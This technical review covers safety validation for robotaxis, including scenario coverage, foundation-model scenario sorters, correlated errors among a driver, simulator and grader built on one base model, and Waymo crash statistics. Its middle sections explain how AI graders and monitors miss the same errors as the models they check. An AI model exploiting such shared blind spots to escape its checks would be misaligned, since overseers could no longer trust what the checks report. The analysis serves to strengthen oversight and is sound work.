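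About 75% of all moments in the recordings fitted at least one of the ten types. Adding one more type, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would have raised that figure to 100%. That type is a reasonable way to describe an empty road, but it also means a developer can close a gap in coverage by adding a broad category.

**Scenario types.** ISO 34502 (2022) sets out a general framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has a catalogue of 37 situations that lead to crashes. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) uses it to motivate its choice of scenes. A finer catalogue comes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded ordinary people driving. It groups 95 types of conflict by how the vehicles' paths meet, such as travelling in the same direction, turning across a path or crossing at an intersection. Both catalogues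 describe human driving, so they may leave out conflicts that mainly robotaxis cause, such as when one stops for an obstacle that isn't there.

Developers usually divide each scenario parameter into ranges, or bins, and count the bins they have tested. This doesn't measure how many combinations of bins they have tested. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage of approach angle because its 1,000 or so scenarios reached all eight bins. The scenarios had five parameters, and if each had eight bins, there would be 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations, of which 1,000 scenarios could reach at most about 3%.

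*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) requires tests in every possible combination of bins that remains after irrelevant parameters are removed. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for world-model simulators, requires less testing because it scores only single bins and selected pairs. It also records whether each simulated result is valid enough to count as evidence.

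Even a complete set of bins can be too coarse. Ghalan and colleagues calculated that, on a simulated arterial road, one network's steering error was 37% of the allowed limit in full-strength low sun but 187% at 60% strength. On their highway, no intermediate strength was worse than full strength. A bin size that works in one ODD may therefore hide a failure in another.

*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) sorts NHTSA's 2021 crash records for automated vehicles into 20 groups and generates one test for each, so the tests cover every group. But the researchers chose the number of groups, and with 200 groups the same 20 tests would have covered 10%.

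### Zoox's scenario sorter

People can't label millions of recordings by hand, so developers have started to use large models to sort them. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which used a foundation model to choose which recorded scenarios to simulate for each new release.

Zoox's model is a masked autoencoder. Each input is a ten-second recording, described by the tracked objects, the traffic lights and the lines on the road map. During training, Zoox hides part of this information at random. An encoder turns the rest into embeddings, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the full scene from them. The loss measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. Zoox trained the model on 14 million recordings in about 13 hours. It has 34 million parameters, which makes it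 much smaller than the driving models described earlier.

Zoox then averages the embedding of its own car over the ten seconds, which gives 64 numbers per scenario. Scenarios with similar numbers form a cluster. In one cluster, the car waits to turn left while a pedestrian or cyclist blocks the way. In another, it edges around double-parked vehicles.

To estimate difficulty, Zoox froze the encoder and trained a small network on top of it with 80,000 re-simulated recordings, half of which ended in a collision. The network scores the chance of a collision between 0 and 1. Farid and colleagues accept that some of the training collisions were false alarms caused by the replay.

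The sampling method DICE adds the difficulty score to the 64 numbers and clusters the scenarios again. It picks each cluster with a probability proportional to *K* + *d*, where *d* is the cluster's average difficulty and *K* is a constant. With *K* = 1, DICE picks the hardest cluster at most twice as often as the easiest, so easy driving still gets tested.

Farid and colleagues tried this on 800,000 scenarios, or about 50,000 miles. Simulating all of them produced 1,300 collisions, so a random tenth would contain about 130. Choosing only the most difficult scenarios found collisions fastest but missed 8% of the clusters. DICE found collisions more slowly but represented every cluster well. It also lets Zoox estimate the total number of collisions. If a cluster has 10,000 scenarios and a sample of 500 produces five collisions, the estimate is 100 collisions.

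Farid and colleagues show the saving as a curve rather than a single percentage. They estimate that full simulation would cost about $93,000 for each code change if a developer simulates 500,000 miles to check that a violation happens less than once in 50,000 miles. Their inputs give about $23,000 for one service area, so the total seems to assume four. Simulating a tenth of the scenarios would cut the $93,000 to $9,300.

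The method has two weaknesses that matter for a safety case. The difficulty scores are based on collisions by earlier software, and a new student may struggle with different scenarios. The inputs also contain only objects that the car's perception system detected. If that system missed a pedestrian, the recording looks like an empty road and may end up in an easy cluster.

### Newer sorters

In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and the self-driving developer Nuro sort recordings with a fixed catalogue instead of clusters. They fine-tuned a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters to answer yes or no, from still images of each scene, for 68 of the SHRP2 conflict types. They then used it to label 80,000 scenes and trained a small model, SCOUT, on those labels. SCOUT takes as input features that the car's perception system has already computed.

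| | Teacher | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (F1, maximum 1) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Share of turning conflicts found | 75% | 72% |
| Share of reported turning conflicts that were correct | 87% | 79% |
| Time per scene | 69.4 s | 7.3 s |
| Memory | 42.7 GB | 1.6 GB |

For a safety case, false reports of conflicts are worse than missed conflicts because they count as experience the developer doesn't have. A missed conflict makes coverage look too low, which leads to extra testing. About a fifth of the turning conflicts that SCOUT reports are false. The reference labels also came mostly from an automated program, so the scores measure agreement with that program more than with people.

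Other researchers use a model to create the categories. *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graph* (2025) does this because hand-made catalogues are hard to scale and lack variety. Someone still has to choose the number of categories, however.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) calculated how many scenarios a data set needs before one can be 95% sure that it includes every category that makes up at least 0.1% of driving. The result depended heavily on the number of categories: 3,853 scenarios for 64 categories, 29,986 for 128 and 35,773 for 253. Their training set had 9,841 scenarios, which was enough for 64 categories but far too few for 128. They found no reliable way to determine the right number of categories.

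### Waymo's search for severe scenarios

Waymo's high-severity criterion concentrates on the situations that could injure people badly, which it calls high injury potential scenarios. According to Favarò and colleagues, the assessment has three parts:

- Waymo checks how well its testing covers the "reasonably foreseeable" scenarios of this kind.
- It judges how well it is reducing the number of unknown ones, for example by tracking how often it discovers a new one.
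- It predicts how the release will perform in them, including whether the car would collide and whether it would have contributed to the conflict.

Waymo groups the scenarios by type of conflict and, within each group, prioritises those whose frequency is above a threshold it hasn't published. For some key situations, it also sets requirements both for when its car starts the conflict and for when the car has to respond to one.

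The second part is unusual because it deals with scenarios that aren't on any list yet. A falling discovery rate is good evidence of coverage, unless it is falling because Waymo's cars keep to familiar streets and conditions or because its sorting method classifies new scenarios as known ones.

### Estimating what is still missing

Statistics offers a way to turn the discovery rate into a probability. The Good-Turing estimate, which Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, trace to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

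Chance that the next sample is of an unseen type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of samples and *f*₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If 40 scenario types appear exactly once in 10,000 independent samples, the chance that the next sample is of an unseen type is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

The formula works because each sample can be treated as if it were drawn after all the others. Exactly 40 of the 10,000 samples are of a type that doesn't appear among the other 9,999, so about 0.4% of samples would have been new.

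Even if the chance per sample is small, a large fleet can still meet many situations of a new type. In another million samples, about 4,000 would belong to types missing from the first 10,000. The estimate also ignores risk, so a plastic bag counts as much as a child on a sledge. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes weighting each type by its risk, though a developer can only guess the risk of a type it has never seen. The paper also counts types with too few examples, since seeing something once is hardly enough to show that a car can handle it.

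Driving data break the assumption that samples are independent. Suppose a Waymo car films a street parade for five minutes, and the recording is split into 30 ten-second clips. The fleet has met one parade, but the data contain 30 sightings of that type, so it doesn't count towards *f*₁ and the estimate is too low.

Pananjady and colleagues show how large this error can get. In their example, there are far more types than samples, all types are equally common, and each sample repeats the previous one 95% of the time. The Good-Turing estimate then averages at most 5%, while the true chance of an unseen type averages at least 75%. Their remedy is to compare each sample only with samples far enough away in the sequence. An autonomous-vehicle developer could do something similar by counting each parade once instead of counting every clip of it.

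A changing ODD is harder to correct for. The estimate applies only to driving that resembles the sample, so an estimate of 0.4% from Phoenix is almost useless for Denver in winter. Even if two cities have the same approved conditions, one may get much more rain than the other, as Favarò and colleagues point out. A new release can also change the sample by getting into situations that the old one avoided.

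### When the sorter misses a difference

All these figures depend on which scenarios count as the same type. A foundation model groups scenarios by its own measure of similarity, so it may group two scenes that require opposite actions. For example, images of a cyclist riding away from the car's path and of one riding into it may differ by only a few pixels.

Merging types makes coverage look better without any new testing. If the sorter puts 30 of the 40 types that appeared once into common groups, the Good-Turing estimate falls from 0.4% to 0.1%. Pal and colleagues note that merging can only increase the count for each type, so a coarse sorter gives a lower bound on the true blind spot.

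It also weakens Zoox's sampling. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 scenarios includes ten in which a cyclist rides against traffic. A random sample of 500 from that cluster has about a 60% chance of including none of them.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that this could happen, in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They made pairs of CARLA images that differed in one fact, then trained simple classifiers to detect that fact from the activations of small vision-language models. The classifiers could easily tell whether a pedestrian was present, but often could not tell which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing. Averaging over the whole image removed much of the information about direction, and accuracy fell quickly with the object's distance.

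Weather may cause similar problems. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that vision-language models often gave the same answer after researchers changed a clear scene to fog, rain or snow. Zoox's sorter uses tracked positions and headings, so these image results don't apply to it directly. But it averages over ten seconds, which could blur the order of events.

One way for developers to test for this is to adapt the image pairs, making some pairs of scenarios that differ only in something that matters for safety, such as a cyclist's direction, and control pairs that differ only in something harmless, such as the colour of a parked car. A good sorter separates the scenarios in each safety pair and groups those in each control pair together, at 50 metres as well as at five. If a pair fails, a classifier like those of Theodoridis and colleagues can help find the cause. If the classifier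 can detect the difference in the embedding, the clustering step is probably at fault. Otherwise, the model may need retraining.

Another test is whether the vehicles in each category go on to do the same thing. Roßberg and colleagues recorded whether each vehicle kept its lane, moved left or moved right. A category scores 0 if all its vehicles did the same and 1.585 if the three actions were equally common. On new data, the average score was 0.56 with 64 categories and 0.35 with 253. For a safety case, the developer could instead score whether the scenarios in a category require the same action. If half of them require the car to yield and half don't, the category is too broad.

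A third option is to write an exact definition of a scenario and search the data for it. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) presents a way to do this that guarantees the matches are correct if the labels are correct. The developer can then check whether the sorter put the matches in one group or split them across several.

The developer could test the discovery rate by removing every recording of one known type, such as wrong-way drivers, rebuilding the groups and then feeding the removed recordings back in. If the sorter puts them in existing groups, it would probably have missed a new type of situation too. The developer should then split those groups and recalculate its coverage, which will usually fall.

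## When driver, simulator and grader share one base model

A blind spot in the sorter makes coverage look too high. It does more harm if the driving model shares it, because the car can then make a mistake that no test flags. Waymo's design leaves room for this. Waymo wrote in August 2026 that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework", but in its December 2025 post it describes the Driver, Simulator and Critic as "all fueled by the same underlying AI", the Waymo Foundation Model.

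Engineers call this danger common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two safeguards they assumed were independent. Waymo adapts the Critic to its own task, so the Driver and the Critic are not the same model, but the safety case still depends on how often the Critic misses the same things as the Driver.

### What sharing gains

Sharing a base model saves money, because Waymo trains its largest model once and then adapts it into the driver, simulator and grader. If the base model gets better at recognising temporary road signs, all three can improve. According to Waymo's August post, the industry's older approach of using a specialised model for each small task becomes impossible to maintain at scale.

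Sharing a base model also keeps the models consistent. According to Waymo, the foundation model's explicit list of objects and parts of the road makes simulation more efficient and gives the Critic verifiable signals. If the Critic and the Driver used different definitions of a blocked lane, the Critic would flag good driving as bad, and engineers would investigate false alarms.

### One blind spot in three places

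Suppose the foundation model tends to mistake a road worker crouching behind a traffic cone for part of the cone, and both the Driver and Critic students inherit the error. The Driver passes the worker too closely. The Critic interprets the log as a car passing a cone at a normal distance and flags nothing. Waymo therefore never generates a better version of the drive, and the outer learning loop doesn't start.

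The Simulator may not help either, because a model that barely distinguishes crouching workers from cones will rarely generate such workers. In the inner loop, where the Driver learns from rewards, the Critic does not penalize the close pass, and the Driver could even earn a reward for maintaining its speed.

Some features of the design could break this chain. Training the Critic for its own task may teach it distinctions the Driver lacks. A Critic that works from logs can also use what happened later, such as the worker standing up after the car has passed. Waymo has not disclosed whether its Critic uses later events, or how often the Critic and the Driver miss the same hazard.

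### How a small overlap weakens a second check

Suppose the Driver misses a hazard once in 1,000 cases and a checker misses it once in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss it once in 100,000 cases.

Now suppose that the checker shares the blind spots behind a tenth of the Driver's misses. In 10 million cases, the Driver misses 10,000 hazards. The checker misses all 1,000 in the shared blind spots and 1% of the other 9,000, which is 90. Both fail 1,090 times, or about once in 9,200 cases. That is about 11 times as often as with independent errors.

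A better checker would hardly change this. If it missed only one in 1,000 of the other hazards, the 90 joint failures from those hazards would fall to nine, but the 1,000 shared failures would remain, so the two would still fail together about once in 9,900 cases.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

Joint failure rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

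Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. In the example, *ρ* is only about 0.03.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculated in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that proving a correlation is this low takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly. A developer can learn more from each case by running the checker on hazards that the Driver is known to have missed. Out of 100 such hazards, an independent checker would miss about one, while the checker in the example would miss about 11. The developer has to find the 100 hazards without using the checker, for instance from collision reports or by having people review random recordings.

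### How often models make the same mistakes

Even models that use different sensors have overlapping errors. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on public driving recordings with 187,544 labelled objects. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. Both detectors missed the same 31.2% of objects, more than the 21.3% expected if their misses were independent.

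Much of this overlap comes from objects that are hard for any detector, such as distant or hidden ones. But even within 10 metres of the car, both detectors missed the same 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their errors were independent. These are research models, and a robotaxi's detectors should miss far fewer objects. Still, the errors overlapped even though the detectors were separate models with separate sensors, and a shared base model could increase the overlap.

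Whether two models make the same errors seems to depend more on their training data than on their design. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers and found error correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 when both learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from different ones. Changing the architecture or the method of setting the starting weights made almost no difference. If this holds for driving models, giving the Critic a new architecture would do little to make its errors differ from the Driver's as long as both learned from the same recordings.

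The largest studies of correlated errors use language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a separate comparison of 349 models from a leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

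Adding checkers doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli had nine language models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so the panel would probably do better on clearer ones.

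**Grading related models.** *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest parallel to the Critic. Nine language models graded the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

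Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from using a different base model, which is an obvious remedy for the Critic. They tested 15 language models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

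This result may be too pessimistic for driving. The language models made so many errors that pairs would often have been wrong together even if their errors were independent, and correlation accounted for only about half of their shared errors. In the driving example, where errors are rare, correlation accounts for about 90% of them, so lowering it would remove a much larger share of the joint failures.

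Other features of the language-model studies may not transfer to driving. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest shared error pattern among 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mostly on one small model, and a driving model has no answer letters. Language-model judges also usually get only text, while the Critic may have lidar data and a record of what happened next. The studies are good evidence that separate models can share errors and that graders can favour related models, but they don't provide an error rate for Waymo's Critic.

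### When a grader and a planner share code

A fault in ordinary software can have the same effect as a learned blind spot. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a fault in NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark. NAVSIM runs a planner's path and the recorded human path through the same code, and does not penalize the planner for breaking certain rules if the human path also broke them.

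With some versions of the underlying software libraries, this code put both paths kilometres off the road. The scorer then excused nearly all violations of three basic rules, such as staying on the road. A test planner that received no information about other traffic scored 79.6, above the human's 74.0. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty step, the blind planner scored 13.3 and the human 88.9. Including a planner that was sure to be bad revealed the fault, which comparing scores alone would not have done. A developer could test its Critic the same way, by having it grade a deliberately blind Driver.

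### How independent is the onboard validation layer?

The Critic works after the drive or in simulation. On the road, Waymo relies on the onboard validation layer, which it describes in its August post as "independent" and as a "separate, AI-based safety system". The layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it, and acts as a "hard backstop" to stop a path that would break a limit or risk a collision.

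A system can be separate and AI-based at the same time, but a learned checker can also learn the same blind spots. Independence would require several kinds of separation:

| | What independence would require | What Waymo's two posts disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training and test scenes that the Driver's models did not select or label | Nothing |
| Training | No weights, labels or rewards from the foundation model or the Critic | The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI" |
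| Sensors | Its own way of getting from raw sensor data to a list of obstacles | The World Decoder, which generates the car's paths, also outputs "signals for trajectory validation" |
| Code | Its own software for timing, positions and maps | Only that the layer is separate |
| Team | Different people to write and test its requirements | Nothing |

The entry on sensors is the most worrying. If the validation layer relies on the World Decoder's signals, part of its evidence comes from the model it is checking. Waymo may use these signals only to supplement independent perception, but it hasn't explained which components receive them.

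Separate models would still share the car's physical sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that having camera, lidar and radar may not be enough when a software fault freezes or delays their data before the system combines it. A validation layer with its own neural network would approve a path through a pedestrian if it and the Driver both received an old image of an empty crossing.

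Waymo also hasn't published how often the layer intervenes, how often it misses a dangerous path, or what the car does after a rejection. Without those figures, someone writing a safety case can't calculate the risk of a crash by multiplying the Driver's failure rate by the layer's.

### Guards that follow written rules

Recent research has tested simpler guards with rules that people can read. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that applies five rules to a trained driving model in the CARLA simulator. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't.

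On routes with unfamiliar objects and layouts, the guard raised the success rate from 70.7% to 81.3%. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and vehicle collisions from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72% to 92%. On familiar routes, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 92.3%.

The guard's rules are independent of the driving model, but most of its information comes from the model's own detections, map of the scene and planned path. Radar is a partial second source, which lets the guard brake for a solid object that the model doesn't recognise. In one test, the model accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped the car. When the model planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard could stop the car but couldn't find a better route.

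*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) combines a check made while driving with extra safety penalties in training. The check compares several variations of the planned path and picks the safest. Failures such as collisions and leaving the road fell from 653 to 340 in 12,146 scenes, though the results don't show how much of this came from the check. DriveSafer depends on the model's predictions of where other road users will move, on a map, and on knowing the car's position to within a lane.

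A guard that shares the driving model's perception can still be useful, because many crashes come from bad planning. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined crashes of an academic model, DiffusionDrive, in simulations where other vehicles were placed or steered to endanger it. In 95.9% of the crashes, the model had detected the other vehicle.

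Even when the system detects the vehicle, a simple planner might not avoid it. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) replaced the planner of another academic model, UniAD, with 16 textbook planners and kept its perception unchanged. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 (17%) of the 182 simulated runs in which UniAD's own planner hit a car. It did much better with stationary and oncoming cars but no better with cars that steered towards it.

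These results suggest that a rule-based guard can catch some planning errors even if it shares all its perception with the Driver. It can't catch the case of the crouching worker, who is missing from both the Driver's list and the guard's. As a guard removes more planning errors, objects missing from both lists account for a larger share of the remaining crashes.

A guard can also hide a decline in the Driver. Guan and colleagues warn that runtime filters can mask a planner's weaknesses, and ask researchers to report what triggers a filter and how often it intervenes. Suppose a new student generates twice as many dangerous paths as the last one, and the guard blocks them all. The crash rate would stay the same even though the safety margin had shrunk. The safety case should therefore report interventions per million miles for each release, and the student's results without the guard.

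### Checks from outside the models

Waymo can reply that real driving, human reviewers and the laws of physics can still show its models to be wrong. These checks don't depend on the foundation model, and each limits how long a shared error can go unnoticed.

Crashes are the most independent evidence available, because a collision leaves damage and often a witness, whether or not the Critic flags it. But this evidence arrives after the harm, and serious crashes are rare enough that a dangerous driving behavior can persist for millions of miles. For example, if the car passes 50 crouching workers too closely without hitting one, there is no crash to investigate.

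A rider or an engineer can recognise a hazard that all the models missed, but the engineer has to see the recording first. If the Critic chooses which recordings engineers review, they will also miss the hazards it doesn't recognise.

Reviewing a random sample avoids this but takes a lot of work. In the earlier example, where the Driver and the checker share a blind spot once in 10,000 cases, reviewers would need about 30,000 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reviewers also share some mistakes with one another. Kohli found that human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the measure that gave nine language models 2.2 independent votes, so they were more independent than the models but not fully independent.

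Some physical checks need almost no information about the scene. A program can calculate whether a path requires more grip than the tyres have, and no blind spot in the foundation model changes the answer. But collision checks need the distance to the obstacle. A car that can brake at 4 metres per second squared can stop within distance *d* from a speed of √(2 × 4 × *d*), ignoring reaction time. If the perception system places an obstacle at 40 metres when it is really at 20, the formula, though correct, allows 64 km/h, and the car hits the obstacle at 46 km/h.

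A developer can test for these dependencies before release by adding faults on purpose. It could delete a pedestrian from the Driver's list of objects in a simulation, leave the raw sensor data unchanged, and record whether the validation layer rejects the path and whether the Critic flags the drive. If both react, they have another source of information about the pedestrian. If neither does, the safety case should count the Driver, the validation layer and the Critic as one safeguard against missed pedestrians.

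## Disengagement and crash data

Driving on public roads can expose errors that a developer's driving, simulation and grading models all share. California's disengagement reports used to be the best-known figures on such driving. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving during testing, and every company with a California testing permit had to report its disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year.

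Companies' figures for miles per disengagement weren't comparable, though people often used them to rank the companies. Suppose company A tests on quiet suburban streets and tells its test drivers to wait as long as they safely can before taking over. Company B tests in central San Francisco and tells its drivers to take over as soon as they have any doubt. A might report one disengagement every 50,000 miles and B one every 1,000, even if B has the better software. B could also improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer, which would make its testing more dangerous.

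Most disengagements were harmless, too, as Waymo found when it simulated its Phoenix test drives without the takeovers.

California ended the disengagement reports in its April 2026 rules. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old rule covered every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, and did not provide "meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says commenters had asked for this narrower measure because they considered reporting routine deactivations a burden.

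| Reason for the takeover | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| The test driver's shift ends | Report | Don't report |
| The lidar stops working | Report | Report |
| The driver takes over near a school as a precaution | Report | Don't report |
| The student model wrongly expects a pedestrian to wait, and the driver brakes | Report | Unclear |

The unclear case matters most for a distilled student. When a student misjudges a pedestrian, the network is still running normally, so no warning appears. One company could reasonably decide that this isn't a malfunction, while another could call it a degradation and report it. The figures would again depend on company policy. For its own safety case, a developer should still record every takeover and simulate what would have happened without it.

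### Federal crash reports

Driverless cars have no test driver to take over, so the main public evidence about their safety comes from crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with level 2 automation or higher if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. At first, companies had to report almost any contact. Their reports included a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot and another that was hit by a parking-gate arm.

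In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made these reports comparable with police records of human crashes. Their study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They started with 1,692 records on level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real crash, which left 736.

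For each of these, the researchers read the company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22%). Simply counting records would therefore have overstated the number of such crashes more than tenfold.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort the SGO reports and found other ways they can mislead. Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. Searching the 2021–2024 crashes for "None" therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because fleet operators tow a car that can't resume automated driving even if the damage is light. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed.

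NHTSA amended the order for the third time in June 2025. The new version sets minimum amounts of property damage for reporting, closer to the thresholds at which human drivers must call the police. The number of reports could therefore fall without any change in safety. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, so trends in those crashes are more reliable than trends in the total. NHTSA publishes the older and newer reports in separate files, according to Waymo's release notes (2025). The amendment also removed the zip code from the reporting form, but NHTSA restored it that September.

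### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest comparison on its Safety Impact Data Hub. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its SGO crashes with a human benchmark, the number of crashes that average human drivers in those areas would have had over the same distance:

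| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% | −85% to −99% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the counts. It shows its confidence intervals only as bars on a graph. The intervals in the table come from the standard formula for counts of rare events and do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

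The serious-injury result is the least certain because it depends on three crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this category only once a police report confirms the injury. Until then, Waymo marks the case as "unknown", so the number could rise.

Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check, although they too had to use Waymo's mileage figures. In about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, they found 64 Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, it was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Waymo said the results validated its own earlier analysis, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

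Waymo's own researchers have published two peer-reviewed comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles up to October 2023. It found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. Their 2025 follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

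Insurance claims provide a benchmark that doesn't depend on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, counted liability claims from other parties over 3.8 million Waymo miles and compared them with claims against human drivers in the same zip codes. Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. A follow-up covering 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo reports that all four differences were statistically significant. Three of the six researchers on the 2024 study also co-wrote Waymo's crash papers, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

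### How to build a human benchmark

Crash rates differ between freeways and city streets, so Waymo and IIHS both exclude freeways from the crash and mileage data for human drivers. The results therefore support claims about surface streets, but not about freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles so far.

Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. In its simplest form, the adjusted benchmark is:

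Benchmark = Σ *wᵢrᵢ*

Here *rᵢ* is the human crash rate in area *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of Waymo's miles in that area. Suppose that humans crash eight times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 3.2. If Waymo does 60% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6. (These numbers are invented.)

The choice of benchmark makes the biggest difference in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS got 1.27 by using the whole urban area without weighting it by Waymo's routes. Comparing Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 with the IIHS benchmark is a deliberately harsh test, and Waymo's rate is still 47% lower. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends on the benchmark, but its rate is lower than both.

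Under-reporting by humans also affects the comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that drivers may not report a crash because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums, while a robotaxi company risks its business if it fails to report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury rate upward, to 3.77 per million miles across all its cities. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. IIHS corrects for the same problem by dropping Waymo crashes that a human probably wouldn't have reported.

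Waymo's crash rate and the national rate also need to use the same unit. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own vehicles that were involved in crashes, so its rate is comparable only to the rate of crashed vehicles. Comparing it to the rate of crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is.

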